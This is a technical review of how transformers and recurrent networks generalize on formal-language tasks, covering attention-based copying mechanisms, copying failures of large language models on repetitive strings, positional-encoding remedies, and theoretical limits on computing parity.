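Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to see whether the Chomsky hierarchy, a ranking from formal language theory, could predict which networks would generalize to longer strings. The hierarchy sorts tasks by the simplest machine that can solve them. Regular tasks, such as parity, need only a finite-state automaton. Deterministic context-free tasks, such as reversing a string, also need a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. Context-sensitive tasks, the highest class in the study, need a tape on which the machine can reach every cell. One of these is string duplication, in which the network reads abaab and must write it twice.

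The networks were trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The score was the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over all test lengths, and 90% counted as success. Guessing scores 50% on both tasks. In the main experiment, the networks read a blank token for each symbol they had to write, instead of their own earlier output. Delétang and colleagues also tested versions that read their own output.

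| Network | Parity: best run | Parity: average | Duplication: best run | Duplication: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100.0 | 95.5 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| LSTM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Transformer | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Transformer that reads its own output | as above | as above | 100.0 | 92.7 |

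The hierarchy predicted the results of recurrent networks fairly well. Simple recurrent networks solved all four regular tasks but none of the tasks at higher levels. Networks with a stack also solved most of the deterministic context-free tasks, and networks with a tape solved several context-sensitive ones.

The hierarchy's ranking did not match how hard the tasks were for transformers. They stayed near chance on parity, which is in the lowest class, but scored 91.9% on sorting strings made from five different symbols, a context-sensitive task that requires only counting. The transformer that read its own output duplicated strings perfectly but scored 53.5% on reversing them, which the hierarchy ranks as easier. The 52.8% score on duplication in the main experiment was therefore due to the blank tokens, not a general inability to copy.

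More layers and more training did not improve the parity score, which stayed between 49.9% and 52.0% across models with 5 to 25 layers and runs of 100,000 to 10 million training steps. Positional encodings cannot be the whole explanation for the failure, because one of the five settings had none and also failed.

In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues object that the Chomsky hierarchy ranks machines that accept or reject strings, while most of these tasks turn one string into another. Delétang and colleagues avoided accept-or-reject tasks because they knew of no general way to generate good examples of strings to reject. Butoi and colleagues generate half of these examples at random and the other half by making a few random edits to strings in the language.

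The objection matters little for parity, which is already a yes-or-no question. It changes the duplication task, because the network must now decide whether a string is the same word written twice. A random string of 40 bits has about a one-in-a-million chance of being a doubled word, so random examples would be easy to reject. A doubled word with one bit changed forces the network to compare the two halves. On 18 languages tested this way, recurrent networks again often did better than transformers. None of the networks generalized perfectly beyond the regular languages, except when deciding which of two symbols is in the majority.

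## How attention copies a sequence

A transformer can copy by content or by position. Suppose it has read 7 3 9 4 and has written 7 3 so far. To copy by content, it searches the input for the tokens it has just written, finds 7 3, and writes the next token, 9. To copy by position, it reads the third token of the input because it is about to write its third token.

Copying by position is correct for every string because each output token has exactly one source, but working out the right position takes attention several steps. Attention is well suited to finding matching content because it compares queries with keys, though copying this way can go wrong when the tokens it matches occur more than once.

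### The induction head, token by token

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and outputs the token that followed it. The circuit needs two layers because a key in the first layer depends only on the token at its own position. If a 9 follows a 3, the key at the 9 holds no information about the 3. One head in the first layer therefore reads the previous token and adds it to the vector at the current position, so the vector at the 9 contains both "9" and "comes after 3". A head in the second layer builds its keys from the "comes after" part, its queries from the current token, and its values from the token at each position.

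For the input 7 3 9 4, with a marker at each end, the second layer works as follows:

| Current token | Key that matches | Token at that position | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-input marker | "comes after the start marker" | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | "comes after 7" | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | "comes after 3" | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | "comes after 9" | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | "comes after 4" | End-of-input marker | Stop |

At the first step, the end-of-input marker has not occurred before, so the model must learn to link it to the start marker. At the last step, the head retrieves the end-of-input marker, which the output layer must translate into "stop".

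Matching a single token fails when a digit repeats. In 7 3 3 9, both the second 3 and the 9 come after a 3. Once the model has written 7 3, the two positions get equal weight, so it is as likely to write 9 as 3. If it correctly writes 3, three positions now come after a 3: the second 3 of the input, the 9, and the 3 just written. Two of them hold a 3, so the model writes a third 3 instead of the 9. Matching the last two tokens solves the problem, because only the 9 comes after 3 3.

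Altabaa and colleagues tested content lookup as a separate task. Their small transformers learned to do a single lookup, even on inputs longer than those in training, but did not learn tasks that chain two or three lookups. The researchers also proved that, for one family of lookup tasks, a single softmax head needs a width proportional to m, the size of the task. For the same tasks, a transformer of fixed depth and precision whose heads can only take plain averages needs a width that grows almost as fast as 2ᵐ.

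### Matching longer runs of tokens

Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that matches the last n tokens (an n-gram) instead of only the last one, and they bounded its error rate.

The first layer has n + 1 heads, each with a different window size. The first head sees only the current token, the second sees the last two tokens, and so on up to n + 1. Each head weights the tokens in its window equally, so it outputs the average of their vectors. An encoding that Jelassi and colleagues call Hard-ALiBi creates these windows by masking every token outside them, just as the causal mask hides later tokens.

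The feed-forward part then recovers the individual tokens by subtraction. Suppose the last three tokens were the numbers 6, 1 and 5. Their average is 4, and the average of the last two is 3, so the token two steps back is 3 × 4 − 2 × 3 = 6. This gives each position a query made of the n latest tokens, including the current one, and a key made of the n tokens before the current one. The value is the current token.

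A single head in the second layer compares the queries with the keys, using no positional information. Each token's code is a vector of length one, so a full match of n tokens scores n. With 26 letters, a code can consist of five entries that are each plus or minus 1/√5. The codes of two different letters share at most four entries, so their dot product is at most 0.6. If n is 4, the right position scores 4 and any other scores at most 3.6. Multiplying all scores by 50 widens the smallest possible gap from 0.4 to 20, so each wrong position gets at most about two billionths of the weight of the right one.

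At the start of the output, the model has not yet written n tokens to match, so the construction copies the first n tokens by position. It labels the first input tokens by their distance from the start marker and the first output positions by their distance from the end-of-input marker, then pairs those with equal distances. Heads with short windows can measure these distances because the distances are not much longer than n.

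The construction copies a string perfectly if no n-gram occurs in it twice. For random strings of length L over V symbols, Jelassi and colleagues proved that the probability of a repeat is below L²/Vⁿ. Each extra token in the n-gram requires one more head and divides this bound by V. With 26 letters, the strings can be about five times as long for the same bound. The length the model can copy therefore grows exponentially with n, while its width grows linearly.

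The choice of n makes a big difference. About a third of strings of 1,000 random letters have no repeated 4-gram, but about 96% have no repeated 5-gram. To keep the expected number of repeats in 1,000 random tokens below 0.01, the model must match 6 tokens if they are letters and 26 if they are bits.

### How many tokens trained models match

To see what a transformer learns in training, Jelassi and colleagues trained a 12-layer model of about 160 million parameters with Hard-ALiBi on random strings of letters. They tested it on strings in which they had replaced one n-gram with a copy of another from the same string. Different tokens usually followed the two occurrences, so a model that matched only those n tokens could not tell which token to write next.

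Accuracy stayed about the same when the repeated run had up to four tokens and fell when it had five or more, as one would expect from a model that looks up 5-grams. Jelassi and colleagues also calculated how often a perfect n-gram copier would succeed on random strings of each length, and the trained model's accuracy was close to that of a perfect 5-gram copier. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, the model copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

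The architecture probably helped to set this number. Jelassi and colleagues tried between 2 and 10 heads with short windows and kept the best setting, 6, which is exactly how many such heads their construction needs to match five tokens. This agreement is only suggestive, because a 12-layer model could extend its matches by combining layers. The evidence also comes from a single encoding that they designed for n-gram lookup, and may not hold for transformers with other encodings.

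Short runs of bits cannot all be unique in a long string. There are only 32 different runs of five bits, so any string of 37 bits must contain one of them twice. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, transformers with the usual encodings learned to copy evenly mixed binary strings of up to 100 bits perfectly. Those models must have matched much longer runs or used some information about position.

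### Why position is awkward

A transformer computes each new token at the position of the token before it. If b marker tokens separate an input of L tokens from the output, the source of the next token is L + b − 1 positions back. With three marker tokens, this distance is 6 positions for a string of four tokens and 102 for a string of 100. The distance is the same for every token in a string but changes with the string's length, so the model has to determine that length to find the source token.

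Most current language models encode position with rotary encoding, or RoPE, which rotates each pair of numbers in a query or key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If two tokens both move ten places along, their vectors rotate by the same extra angles, so their match score doesn't change. The score depends only on the contents of the two vectors and the distance between the tokens. Encodings with this property are called shift-invariant. ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, is also shift-invariant, as is a model with no positional encoding. A shift-invariant encoding makes it easy to read the token six places back, but it offers no direct way to read the token L + 2 places back.

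*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* presents a theorem that no one-layer transformer with a shift-invariant encoding can copy all binary strings of up to five bits. The transformer in the theorem is a single attention head whose output goes straight to the prediction, with no feed-forward layer. When the current token is a 0, the query is the same for every string length, and all the 0s in the input have the same key, as do all the 1s. The head therefore favours the same distances whether the string has four bits or five. The markers around the string reveal its length, but the head can only add their values to its average and can't use them to change which distances it favours.

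The printed proof treats two inputs as differing in two places when they differ in three, so the exact figure of five is uncertain. A similar argument works for strings of up to six bits.

### Copying by position with two layers

A second layer removes this obstacle. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* gives a two-layer transformer with rotary encoding that copies binary strings by position alone. The first layer measures how far each token is from a marker, and the second pairs tokens with equal distances.

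In the first layer, every input token divides its attention between the two markers just before the string. The score of one marker includes the sine of an angle that grows with the token's distance from it. The angle stays between 0 and 45 degrees, where the sine increases with the angle, so the ratio between the two attention weights rises steadily along the string. In a model built for strings of up to 1,000 tokens, the ratio is almost exactly 1 at the first token, about 1.47 at token 500 and about 2.03 at token 1,000. The output positions do the same with the two markers just before the output, so the position that writes token 500 also has a ratio of about 1.47.

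The second layer gives the highest score to the input token with the same ratio. Its scores don't depend on whether a token is a 0 or a 1, so repeated patterns don't cause errors.

In this example, the ratios of neighbouring tokens differ by less than 0.1%, so the second layer has to magnify tiny differences. The required magnification grows slightly faster than the square of the maximum string length, so the weights must grow too. The construction works for strings of up to ρ²/(1000 log ρ) tokens, where ρ is the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). That is about 40,000 tokens when ρ is 20,000.

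Bounded weights limit the length of sequence that attention can copy. They also bound the scores, so the largest share of attention that any one token can receive shrinks in proportion to 1/L as the sequence length L grows. The n-gram construction has the same problem, but the factor that multiplies its scores only needs to grow with the logarithm of the length. This may be one reason why training favours copying by content, though there may be a way to copy by position that needs a smaller factor.

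Two layers can copy by position, so when larger transformers fail to do so reliably, the cause must be the solution they learned in training, not a lack of expressivity.

### What the attention maps show

An attention map is a grid that shows how much weight each position gives to every earlier one. In a model that copied purely by position, the last layer's map would show one clean diagonal line, because each output position would attend to the token it copies.

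*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* examines the attention maps of a small transformer with rotary encoding, which has two heads in its first layer and one in its second. Its training strings had 1 to 100 bits, and the share of one symbol varied from 5% to 95%. Uneven strings are repetitive, so training on them pushes a model to learn more than short matches. Models trained only on evenly mixed strings did poorly on uneven ones, as one would expect if they copied by matching content.

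The published attention map comes from a string of 100 bits that the model copied incorrectly. In the second layer, the head gave weight to the correct source tokens but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby. In the first layer, many positions attended to the same few markers around the boundary between input and output, which is how the two-layer construction measures distance. The first layer also showed diagonal lines, where each position attended to a token a fixed number of steps away. An induction head needs this pattern to identify the tokens before the current one. The model therefore appears to combine copying by position with copying by content.

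On a string longer than any in training, attention to the markers became patchy, then broke down once the output passed the longest position the model had trained on. The diagonal lines remained. This suggests that the model had learned to measure distance only over the range covered in training, although a general method exists.

The maps are weaker evidence than the n-gram test. They come from one small model and from strings it got wrong, and a head can give a token a lot of weight without affecting the output much. Switching off the heads that attend to the markers, and then those that produce the diagonals, would show how much the copy depends on each set.

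## When copying fails: repeated text, long text and knowing where to stop

Suppose a model has to copy the string a b c a b d. It has written a b and looks for the next letter by finding a b in the input. The pair occurs twice, followed first by c and then by d, so a two-token match is ambiguous. The model can resolve this by matching three tokens, because the first a b follows the start marker and the second follows c.

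Matching longer stretches of text doesn't help a transformer copy a run of 300 b's. Any short stretch matches hundreds of places in the run, and nearly all of them are followed by the right letter, b, but the model can't tell from these matches when it has copied all 300. It could copy by position instead, but trained models seem to mix matching and position, and large language models make the errors one would expect from that mixture.

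### Tests of large language models

In June 2026, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on copying strings made of two symbols. Reasoning was off for DeepSeek and Qwen and low for Gemini. The strings were 128 to 4,095 symbols long, with 50 in each of five length ranges. Every symbol was a single token for the model being tested.

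The researchers made the strings repetitive in two ways. In one set, 95% of the symbols were the same letter. In the other, they started with one bit and repeatedly replaced the string with two copies of itself separated by a random bit, so 0 might become 0 1 0 and then 0 1 0 0 0 1 0. A string of 4,095 bits built this way contains the same block of 2,047 bits twice. A model that copies by matching would have to look back more than 2,000 tokens to tell the end of one block from the end of the other.

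Accuracy fell for every model as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. The models also failed on a more practical task, turning a comma-separated list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list. The measurements came from simulated signals, such as a sawtooth wave or a train of pulses, that repeated every 2 to 10 values. The scoring compared only the numbers, so formatting mistakes can't explain the errors.

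To separate repetition from length, the researchers fixed the length at 1,000 symbols. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until it filled the string, then flipped each symbol with a probability between 2% and 30%. With blocks of four, a 2% flip rate leaves 92% of the blocks intact and a 20% rate leaves 41%. At every block length, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus copied less accurately when more blocks were intact.

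The models did worse on the strings that need less memory, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty depended on memory. A string with 2% of its symbols flipped takes roughly 145 bits to describe, and one with 20% flipped takes roughly 725.

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in October with strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. The strings were either random, made up of runs averaging 101 letters, or a single letter repeated throughout. Using 50 strings of each kind at each length, they tested GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro at two reasoning levels, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 without reasoning. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but failed on many of the long repetitive ones.

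When Qwen3.5 was asked to copy 300 b's, one of its answers was 79,984 characters long. The test allowed 20,000 output tokens, which works out to almost exactly four characters per token, so the model was probably still writing b's when it hit the limit. On other strings of 300 identical letters, it stopped too early or wrote nothing. Across all lengths, its answer was empty for 69 of the 250 single-letter strings, 43 of the 250 strings made of runs and none of the random ones. The empty answers suggest a separate fault, since a model that had only lost count would still have written something.

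All the models in these two studies were available by June 2026, so newer ones may do better. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* reports that one smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still failed after fine-tuning on strings dominated by one symbol.

### Why a long run hides its own length

Copying 300 b's is difficult only at the end, where the model must write another b after 299 b's but the stop token after 300. Even with OpenAI's tokenizer o200k_base, which turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb", the model has to stop after exactly 75 tokens.

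Attention is badly suited to tracking the length of a run of b's because it returns a weighted average, and all the b's have the same value. RoPE and ALiBi change the weights but not the values, so moving weight from one b to another has no effect on the output. Only the markers around the string have different values, so the weight on those markers has to reflect the length of the run.

In principle, attention can count repeated b's. If a position spreads its attention evenly over one marker and k b's, the marker's share is 1/(k + 1), which shrinks with every added b. But in long runs the changes become tiny. The share is 0.001 for 999 b's and about 0.000999 for 1,000, a difference of about one millionth.

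Guo and colleagues proved that rounding can completely erase this signal. If a computer keeps only two significant digits and repeatedly adds 1, the sum climbs to 100 and stays there, because 101 rounds back to 100. The same happens in binary. A p-bit number can take at most 2ᵖ values, and a sum of equal positive terms never goes down, so it must stop changing after at most 2ᵖ additions.

The softmax needs two such sums, one of the weights and one of the weighted values. The proof assumes that the model adds the terms from left to right and rounds after each addition. It follows a run of b's through the layers:

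1. Every b enters the first layer as the same vector, because the model adds no positional signal to the tokens themselves.
2. A b far along the run sums over three stretches of text. The earliest stretch, which includes the prompt, contributes the same terms whatever the length of the run. The middle stretch is a long block of identical terms, and the sum stops changing partway through it. The last stretch is a short window in which the effect of distance still varies, but it looks the same from every b.
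3. So all b's beyond a certain point leave the first layer with the same vector.
4. The second layer receives identical vectors from that point on, and the argument repeats with a somewhat later starting point.

After the last layer, the prediction no longer depends on the length of the run, so the model makes the same prediction after 299 b's as after 300 if both numbers are past the threshold. If it correctly writes the last b, it keeps writing b's until it runs out of room.

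The threshold is the sum, over all layers, of 2ᵖ plus the length of the short window. For a model with six layers, 8-bit numbers and no positional encoding, it is 6 × 256 = 1,536 tokens. Adding width or heads doesn't raise it.

The theorem covers models with no positional encoding, and Hard-ALiBi as long as its windows are at most 2ᵖ tokens long. It covers ALiBi only if the model computes the distance penalty by repeatedly adding a rounded step, so that the penalty eventually stops growing. It does not cover RoPE, the sine and cosine encoding of the original transformer, or ALiBi computed directly as a slope times the distance.

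This makes it doubtful that the theorem explains the failures of large models, most of which use RoPE. With 16-bit numbers, the guaranteed threshold for six layers is already 393,216 tokens, while Qwen3.5 failed on 300 letters. The sums may stop changing long before that threshold, but the order of addition also matters. Adding equal terms in pairs gives 2, 4, 8 and so on, which does not stall in the same way. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the argument extends to other ways of adding.

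Their experiments with small models show that the failure is broader than the theorem. They trained six-layer transformers on strings of 1 to 2,000 letters, 10% of them random, 10% a single letter, and the rest made of runs. This is the share of exact copies, including the stop token, just below the longest training length, averaged over three training runs:

| Positional encoding | Random | Runs of about 100 | One letter only |
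|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| Sines and cosines | 97% | 1% | 3% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| ALiBi, computed directly | 100% | 93% | 12% |
| RoPE | 97% | 81% | 26% |

These models had seen single-letter strings of up to 2,000 letters in training, so unfamiliar lengths do not explain the low scores. The RoPE scores also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points. Apparently, the model learned a partial solution to the stopping problem in only some runs.

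### Long strings and the number of possible outputs

Length may be an obstacle to copying, as well as repetition. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, a paper from May 2026, argues that any transformer can produce only a limited number of different texts, which would make most long strings impossible to copy.

The first part of the argument resembles the counting argument for fixed-state models. A prompt of m tokens enters the model as m vectors of d numbers each. If each number lies between −r and r, and the model cannot distinguish values closer together than ε, there are at most

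(1 + 2r/ε)^(d·m)

distinguishable prompts. Each prompt leads to one output if the model always writes its most probable token, so this is also the largest possible number of outputs. There are Vⁿ texts of n tokens over a vocabulary of V, so once n passes a threshold proportional to m, some texts are out of reach. Beyond it, the share of reachable texts falls exponentially.

To test this, the researchers froze several pretrained models and searched for prompt vectors that would make them write a given text. The vectors did not have to match real tokens. For a fixed number of vectors, the search nearly always succeeded on texts up to a certain length, and its success rate dropped sharply beyond that. That length grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, as the formula predicts. For Pythia-160M, a small open model, the formula allows about 840 tokens of output per prompt vector, and the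 measured figure on text from books was about a ninth of that. Across the models, the simplest version of the bound was 8 to 20 times higher than the measured values.

This limit can't prevent copying. A model copying 1,000 tokens has at least 1,000 vectors in its prompt, which by the formula is enough for hundreds of thousands of output tokens.

The paper therefore adds a second theorem, which limits the number of outputs for prompts of any length. It requires the stronger assumption that the model cannot distinguish two prompts, however long, whose vectors occur in nearly the same proportions. The researchers tested the theorem's prediction on the fine-tuned models whose copying collapsed at some length beyond the 50 tokens used in training. Fine-tuning had stopped when a model copied every 50-token string correctly, or after 10,000 steps.

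The collapse is abrupt, as the theorem predicts, but the theorem probably doesn't explain it. With Pythia-160M's dimensions and 16-bit precision, the theorem guarantees unreachable texts only when the length is a number with about 4,000 digits. A model that learned to copy only at lengths close to those in its training data would also fail abruptly, and at much shorter lengths. Changing the positional encoding moves the point of collapse, which also supports this explanation.

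### Giving each token a row and a column

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* proposes an encoding, 2D-RoPE, that keeps the distance from an output token to its source the same for strings of any length. It gives each token a row and a column, and starts a new row after every line break:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | input marker | 7 | 3 | 9 | 4 | line break |
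| Row 1 | output marker | 7 | 3 | 9 | 4 | |

To write the 9 after the 3 in row 1, the model has to read the token one row up and one column to the right of that 3. The same step works for every token and string length. After the final 4, this step leads to the line break, which can serve as the signal to stop.

Like RoPE, 2D-RoPE rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key, but it rotates half of the pairs by row and the other half by column, so a match score can depend on both row and column distances. A single layer can then copy binary strings up to a length limited by the size of its weights. This limit grows at least as fast as the ninth power of the overall weight size, compared with about the square for the two-layer construction with ordinary RoPE. The one-layer construction copies the bits but does not handle the stop token, because it gives every token except 0 and 1 a value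 of zero.

A second theorem shows that if the weights are bounded but the bound is large enough, the weights that minimize the loss on short strings also copy much longer ones. This does not guarantee that gradient descent finds those weights, but the experiments are encouraging. After training on strings of up to 100 bits, one-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times the training length, and twelve-layer models did so at up to 100 times. None of the standard encodings worked reliably far beyond 100 bits.

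They also pretrained language models of 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on binary strings in which one symbol could be much more common than the other. The training strings had at most about 1,000 tokens. These are the copying accuracies of the largest models:

| Length of test string | RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 26.8% | 100% |
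| 4,000 | 0% | 92.0% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 61.8% |

The two models have the same width, vocabulary and numerical precision, so a limit on the number of possible outputs should affect them about equally. But the RoPE model's accuracy collapsed just past its training length, while the other model's did not.

The benefit was smaller in the smaller models. At 4,000 tokens, 2D-RoPE scored 33% with 350 million parameters and 13% with 730 million, though the larger model's score rose to 73% after pretraining on about seven times as much text. Ordinary language ability hardly changed. On a set of common-sense tests, the largest 2D-RoPE model averaged 46.8% and its RoPE counterpart 45.9%, while the smallest 2D-RoPE model was one point behind its counterpart.

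The researchers also compare their fine-tuned models with GPT-5.5 and the other large models, but this is an unfair test of the encoding because the large models had no special training for the task. The RoPE models trained in the same way as the fine-tuned models are better evidence.

2D-RoPE depends on line breaks. When the researchers replaced the line break between input and output with an asterisk, the models largely could no longer copy longer strings. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE learns from the text when to start a new row, and it still worked with the asterisk, but the researchers have not scaled it to practical language-model training.

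The copying tests used strings on a single line, and text that contains line breaks is a harder case. When a model copies a page of 40 lines, the source of each token is about 40 rows up, so the distance again depends on the length of the text. The encoding may therefore work well for lists and short strings without solving the problem for whole documents.

### Storing distances as remainders

Guo and colleagues take a different approach, in which each token records its distance from a marker. The first layer attends only to the marker, and the model rotates the retrieved value by an angle that depends on the distance. Two positions that attend to the same marker therefore get different vectors. RoPE does not rotate the values.

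Each head rotates with its own period. A head with period 3 returns to its starting angle every three tokens, so its output depends only on the remainder when the distance is divided by 3. A second head with period 5 gives the remainder for division by 5, and together they distinguish many more distances than either alone.

Suppose the model has written six letters and needs the seventh. The latest letter is at distance 6 from the marker that starts the output, which gives remainders 0 and 1. The second layer advances both remainders by one, to 1 and 2, and looks for the input token with those remainders. Each head adds cos(2π·x/q) − 1 to the match score, where x is the difference between the two distances and q is the head's period. The added term is zero when the remainders agree and negative otherwise.

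| Distance of input token from the start marker | Remainder for 3 | Remainder for 5 | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | −2.19 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | −1.81 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | −1.50 |
| 22 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The tokens at distances 10 and 12 each match the token at distance 7 on one remainder but not the other. The token at distance 22 matches on both, because 22 − 7 = 15 = 3 × 5, so the model can't tell it from the token at distance 7. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if the periods have no common factor, two distances give the same set of remainders only when they differ by a multiple of the product of the periods.

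The model also uses this lookup to stop. After the last letter, the next distance points to the end-of-input marker, which the output layer turns into the stop token. Because the lookup never compares letters, a run of b's is no harder to copy than random text.

The number of distances the heads can distinguish grows quickly as heads are added. Seven heads with periods 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 can distinguish 510,510 distances. Neighboring angles are at least 21 degrees apart, even for period 17, so low-precision numbers can distinguish them. Guo and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer of this kind can copy every string up to a chosen maximum length and stop correctly. The precision it needs grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of that length.

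They then trained two-layer models with periods 5, 7, 11 and 13 on the same strings as the six-layer models in the earlier table. All three training runs copied perfectly at every tested length up to 2,000, the longest in training. From 2,008 to 5,000 letters, accuracy averaged 98.0% on random strings, 99.6% on strings of runs and 99.8% on single-letter strings. Accuracy dipped at particular lengths, and one run fell to 44% on random strings at its worst length.

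The product of the four periods is 5,005, and accuracy collapsed just beyond that length. At 5,008 letters, accuracy was 0.35% on random strings and 25% on strings of runs. In a string that long, the model can't distinguish the first letter from the 5,006th. When a string repeats a single letter, mixing up those two does no harm, and the model only goes wrong if it confuses a letter with the end marker. On those strings the three runs scored 73%, 91% and 3%. The collapse at the predicted length is strong evidence that the models were using the remainders.

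To test whether it matters that the rotation acts on the values, Guo and colleagues rotated the queries and keys instead, using the same periods, and trained the models for longer. The models did not copy any 2,000-letter string correctly. On strings of one repeated letter, they predicted every letter correctly but never stopped at the right place.

These models only copied strings of 26 letters between fixed markers. Guo and colleagues have not tested how value rotation combines with RoPE, or how it affects tasks that depend on what the values contain, as ordinary language does. The periods also have to be chosen in advance to cover the maximum length, because the method fails suddenly when the length exceeds their product.

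### Numbering the tokens

One can also change the text instead of the model. If the input reads b 1 b 2 b 3, each b is next to a number that occurs only once, so matching by content is unambiguous again. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, call such labels signpost tokens and use them to avoid copying strings with repeated content. Their proof requires the number of distinct labels to grow with the length of the text. A model with a context of N tokens would need about N/2 of them.

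Short training strings would never include the high numbers, so Kraus and colleagues start the numbering at a random point in each training example. On tasks such as evaluating Boolean formulas, the numbering helped small transformers handle inputs longer than those in training. It also generally helped three open language models that received numbered examples in the prompt. None of these experiments tested copying. An exact copy would also require removing the numbers, which roughly double the length of the text.

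## Whether a transformer can compute parity at all

The transformers that Delétang and colleagues trained on parity scored 52% at best, but that doesn't settle whether some setting of the weights would work. If each attention head reads a single position, no transformer of fixed size can compute parity on strings of every length. With ordinary softmax attention, the minimum is two layers. These results are for single-answer parity.

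### Heads that read one position

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved the first two limits on what self-attention can compute. The stronger one applies to hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. This is a simplification, but studies of trained transformers had found that attention often concentrates on one or a few positions.

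Suppose a head at the end of the string attends to the first 1. If we fix the first bit to 1, the head attends to position 1 whatever the other bits are. We can do the same to any single head, because its score for a position depends only on the position and the bit there. We find the position and bit value with the highest possible score and fix that bit.

A transformer has heads at every position, so fixing a separate bit for each head could use up the whole string. Hahn's proof avoids this in two ways. Where one bit value would attract many heads, fixing that bit determines where all of them attend. For the remaining heads, the proof fixes a small share of the bits at random. Each head has a list of the m positions that could attract it most, and the chance that none of them is fixed to the value that attracts the head falls exponentially with m. Most heads depend on different bits, so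 the Lovász local lemma, a theorem from probability theory, guarantees that some choice of values works for every head at once. Each output of the first layer then depends on a limited number of bits, and the proof repeats the argument for the next layer with these outputs as the input.

For any hard-attention transformer, we can fix, say, 10% of the bits so that the output depends on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with the length of the string. A long enough string has free bits outside those c, and flipping one of them changes the parity but not the output, so the model is right on exactly one of the two strings. Pairing up all the strings in this way shows that the model does no better than guessing.

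Hard attention can still check whether a string consists only of 1s, because a single head can look for a 0. Fixing one bit to 0 settles the answer, so the model can then safely ignore the other bits. But the parity of a string remains undetermined until every bit is fixed.

The theorem applies only at enormous lengths. Each time the proof removes a layer with H heads per position, the number of bits that one output may depend on rises from c to c·(2ᶜ·m·H + 1). With eight heads and m = 10, which is far less than the proof needs, one output may depend on 161 bits after one layer and more than 10⁵² after two. Hahn notes that for any maximum length one can build a transformer that is always right on inputs up to that length, though its heads, layers or weights must grow with the maximum.

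Furst, Saxe and Sipser's proof that polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth can't compute parity rests on the same idea of fixing inputs until a layer collapses. In 2022, Hao, Angluin and Frank showed that such circuits can simulate any hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers. The circuit can list every vector that might occur at a position, because there are only polynomially many. The first layer's input has 2n possible vectors, one for each bit value at each position, and if the layer has H heads, its output has at most (2n)^(H+1). To find which position a head reads, the circuit checks that no other position holds a vector with a higher score. Since the circuits can't compute parity, these transformers can't either.

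AC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve. According to Altabaa and colleagues, the hard-attention theory also predicts that transformers cannot tell whether most of the bits are 1s, yet small transformers learn this task and solve it on strings longer than those in training. Unlike hard attention, real attention can average over the whole string.

### Why softmax attention loses confidence

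Hahn's other theorem covers softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. If all match scores lie between −A and A, no position in a string of n tokens gets more than e^(2A)/(n − 1) of the weight. With A = 1 and 1,000 tokens, that limit is 0.74%. Flipping one bit therefore changes a head's output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Later layers can multiply the change by a constant but not by a factor that grows with n.

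Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, but as the strings get longer, the model's output probabilities for them necessarily become almost the same. Hahn applied this idea to a prediction task in which a string could end only after an even number of 1s. The cross-entropy of any fixed transformer's next-symbol predictions converges to that of a model that uses only the frequency of each symbol.

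The theorem assumes that the weights stay fixed, that the positional encodings are bounded, and that no other part of the network responds arbitrarily steeply to small changes. It limits how confident the model can be, but still allows perfect accuracy. For example, a model that gave "odd" a probability of 50.001% on every odd string and 49.999% on every even one would classify every string correctly.

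Hahn also explained why a stronger result is hard to prove. A proof that softmax transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas perfectly would settle the long-open question in complexity theory of whether fixed-depth circuits of threshold gates are weaker than a certain class of deeper circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some value. Fixed-depth circuits of these gates can imitate softmax transformers, just as circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can imitate hard attention.

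Threshold gates can compute parity easily, so no such proof is possible for this task. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) reviews a network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in 1986. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, four gates test whether the number of 1s is at least 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they output 1, 1, 1, 0. Alternately adding and subtracting these outputs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the parity is odd. The network needs one gate per input bit.

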